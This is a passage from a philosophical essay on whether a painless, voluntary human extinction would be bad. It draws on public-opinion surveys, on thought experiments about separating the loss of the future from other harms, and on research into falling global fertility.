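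Rewriting the thought experiment helps less when people fail to grasp how much a long future could contain. Schubert and colleagues found that a short reminder about the long term doubled the share of participants, both British and American, who thought extinction was far worse than near-extinction. The reminder contained little that participants couldn't have worked out themselves, so many of those who didn't receive it had probably neglected the long term.

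Coleman and colleagues asked a thousand Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it should be society's highest priority. To make the scale of extinction clearer, they first asked half the participants the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This half gave a median answer of 9.5 per cent for extinction, compared with 20 per cent for the other half. But when weighing extinction against healthcare, education and other current concerns, they gave it no more priority than the other half did.

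In another experiment, a short course on multiplying the probability of an event by what is at stake did not change participants' priorities either. Perhaps people find it hard to apply what they know about large numbers. Or they may understand the numbers but care more about people who need help now, a possibility the researchers did not examine closely.

Someone who thinks a painless end would be terrible can say that people who disagree have overlooked the future that humanity would lose. Schubert and colleagues reminded participants of that loss, but they could also have reminded them that nobody would be there to miss it, which might have moved judgements the other way. Imagining an empty world can also make it seem worse than it would be, because a reader who pictures a silent concert hall sees it as a visitor would, and there would be no visitors.

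Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people to see extinction as uniquely bad. In both countries, participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to take that view. So were people whose main cause was preventing such catastrophes. Of the 28 who answered the basic question about deaths, 24 thought the final step, to everyone dying, was worse than the step before it. But these people may have joined the cause because they already held that view. Even if reflection does change people's answers, that doesn't show the new answers are better.

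Roberts thinks that before we promote an intuition to others, we should explain it by a broader theory that they can examine for themselves, rather than just insist on it. This is probably the best reply to the worry about hidden influences, because an explanation can be tested against further cases. For example, if people object to extinction because it prevents good lives, they should object less when those lives would be bad.

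The surveys offer some support for that explanation. Americans who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51 (1 would be a perfect match). But when asked whether adding a happy person makes the world better, respondents were close to the midpoint on average, and their answers correlated only weakly (0.22) with thinking extinction bad. So the public's judgements seem to depend on how good the future would be, although many people don't accept the total view's explanation of why that matters.

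### Whether the harms can be taken out

A conditional extinction case isolates the loss of the future only if that loss matters in the same way with and without the other harms. How much it matters might depend on those harms, just as salt is unpleasant by the spoonful but can improve a soup.

The next table shows how two readers might score three outcomes, where a higher score means a worse outcome. Both massacres kill the same number of people.

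| Outcome | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| A massacre, after which the few survivors rebuild | 90 | 90 |
| The same massacre, after which the few survivors have no children | 120 | 120 |
| A peaceful end that everyone chooses | 30 | 0 |

Anna counts the end of humanity as 30 however it happens. Ben counts it as 30 after a massacre but as 0 when everyone has chosen it. He might think survivors should carry on what the dead were forced to abandon, and a peaceful end forces nobody to abandon anything. Ben's view is consistent, but if he considered only the peaceful end, he would wrongly conclude that extinction never matters to him.

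The same problem affects inferences in the other direction. We can't always take a judgement about Parfit's two wars, subtract the horror, and apply what remains to a painless end. This works for Anna but not for Ben, so someone who agrees with Parfit about the wars still has to consider the painless end separately.

A further difficulty is that imagining people without grief may also mean imagining them without the attachments that cause it. If your oldest friend moved away for ever and you felt nothing, you would probably have stopped caring about your friend. Similarly, if the last generation feels no sadness about the end of music, science and family life, perhaps its members no longer care about those things. Readers who see nothing wrong with such an ending may be judging that humanity had already lost most of what made it worth preserving.

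The best reply takes the harms one by one. Pain seems easy to remove, since a painless death doesn't make the life before it any less valuable. Removing coercion changes whether anyone is wronged, but the world afterwards is just as empty. Grief is harder to remove, but a thought experiment can leave some of it in. The last generation might grieve for humanity and still be sure that ending it was right, just as a seventy-year-old violinist can badly miss performing and still be sure that giving it up was right.

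If readers accept the unanimous decision even when the last people mourn, their judgement doesn't depend on those people having stopped caring. Glover's drug example is harder to fix, because the happiness the drug produces is supposed to stop people minding that they have no children. If some harm can't be separated from extinction, there is no painless version to judge, and equivalence views and further-loss views differ much less in practice.

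### From the ideal case to falling birth rates

A reader who still thinks a free, contented and childless end would be acceptable need not accept humanity's actual end. We can approve of a willing kidney donor without approving of surgeons who take kidneys without consent. Roberts and McMahan limit their claims to outcomes that people can bring about, and nobody can bring about the one Glover describes. A defender can reply that an ideal case is meant to help us find out which features matter, so that we can look for them in real cases, and not to give permission.

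The closest real parallel is the worldwide fall in birth rates, which is making generations smaller without killing anyone. A population replaces itself if women have slightly more than two children each on average. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports research concluding that "humanity is likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *demographic winter is coming* notes that one of the economists behind that research, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, disagrees with the United Nations' estimate that humanity is still above replacement. It also notes that some regions' data are unreliable.

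In their book *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso consider what would happen if low birth rates lasted, which they argue is the most likely future. Morris's review, also titled *After the Spike*, quotes their claim that a "stabilized world population would be better, overall, than a depopulating future". Spears and Geruso are comparing a steady population with a shrinking one, whereas the philosophers' cases compare humanity continuing with humanity ending.

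In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) estimate that if the whole world settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American figure for 2020, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350.

Nobody in this projection decides that humanity should end. Geruso and Spears illustrate the American figure with nine women: one has no children, two have one, five have two and one has three. Eight of the nine are mothers. We can't tell whether these women have had too few children by deciding whether a universal refusal to have children would be a crime or harmless.

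Geruso and Spears also think there is little chance that the projection would hold "until the last couple has only one child". They worry that a disaster could wipe out a population of a few million, or a few hundred million, when a larger one would survive. If low birth rates do lead to extinction, the end may therefore be violent, and people who accept a painless end because nobody suffers would lose their reason for accepting it.

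Even without a disaster, the decline might leave people worse off. Geruso's *depopulation and longtermism* cites evidence that a shrinking world might not sustain the material progress of the past century. Old people could also face some of the hardship that Benatar fears from phasing out births. It is also unclear whether people are having as many children as they want. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) attributes the trend to modern life, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. Some parents who stop at two might have had another if it had been less expensive.

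The ideal cases are more useful for separating the reasons for concern. Geruso says that *After the Spike* also argues that future lives are valuable for the people who live them, whatever their effects on others. Conditional extinction cases test this claim. Someone who is neutral about making happy people will reject the claim but can still worry about poverty, loneliness and disaster, because these would harm people who exist.

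On the total view, most of the loss would occur even if humanity never died out but its population became tiny. At the 2022 rate, 30 billion people would be born in about 215 years. A stable population would keep adding good lives long after that, while a tiny one would add very few. Even a small population would satisfy Frick's reason for preserving humanity, if it were safe and flourishing. Ten million births a year and lifespans of eighty years would give a population of about 800 million. Economists and other scientists would have to work out whether that many people could maintain a complex economy and protect themselves from disasters, because no thought experiment can settle it.

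Sidgwick dismissed the fear that too many people would stay childless. That fear is less far-fetched now, but there are still billions of people, so one couple's decision makes almost no difference to whether humanity survives. On Sidgwick's reasoning, celibacy would become harder to excuse as the population became dangerously small, but other considerations, including a woman's right to decide whether to become pregnant, would remain just as strong.

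Even people who think a childless end would be terrible need a further argument to justify telling anyone to have children, and a stronger one to justify force. Spears and Geruso do not demand huge families, as Life & Letters (2025) notes in its introduction to an interview with them. In their 2023 paper, they write that governments typically wreck lives when they try to coerce people into having children or not having them, and that it is far from clear that such policies have changed birth rates much.

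Gentler policies may not achieve much either. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that support for parents can have large effects on a year's births without much changing how many children women have over their lives. Governments are still trying to raise births. Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, mentions new birth-support policies in China and a Russian law against "child-free propaganda". He doesn't think a population should aim to replace itself exactly. Someone can agree with him, and welcome a smaller population, without wanting humanity to end.

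Unlike the last generation in the thought experiments, people in a shrinking population can still choose to have more children. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, accuses Spears and Geruso of dismissing the possibility that later generations will develop different preferences. The accusation is too strong for their 2023 paper, which cites a forecast giving a 10 per cent chance that birth rates will recover enough to reverse the decline by 2300. They have evidence for their pessimism, because lifetime birth rates have not yet rebounded anywhere they have fallen low. But their projections run for centuries, and the evidence covers only a few generations, none of which has lived in a world where children were becoming scarce.
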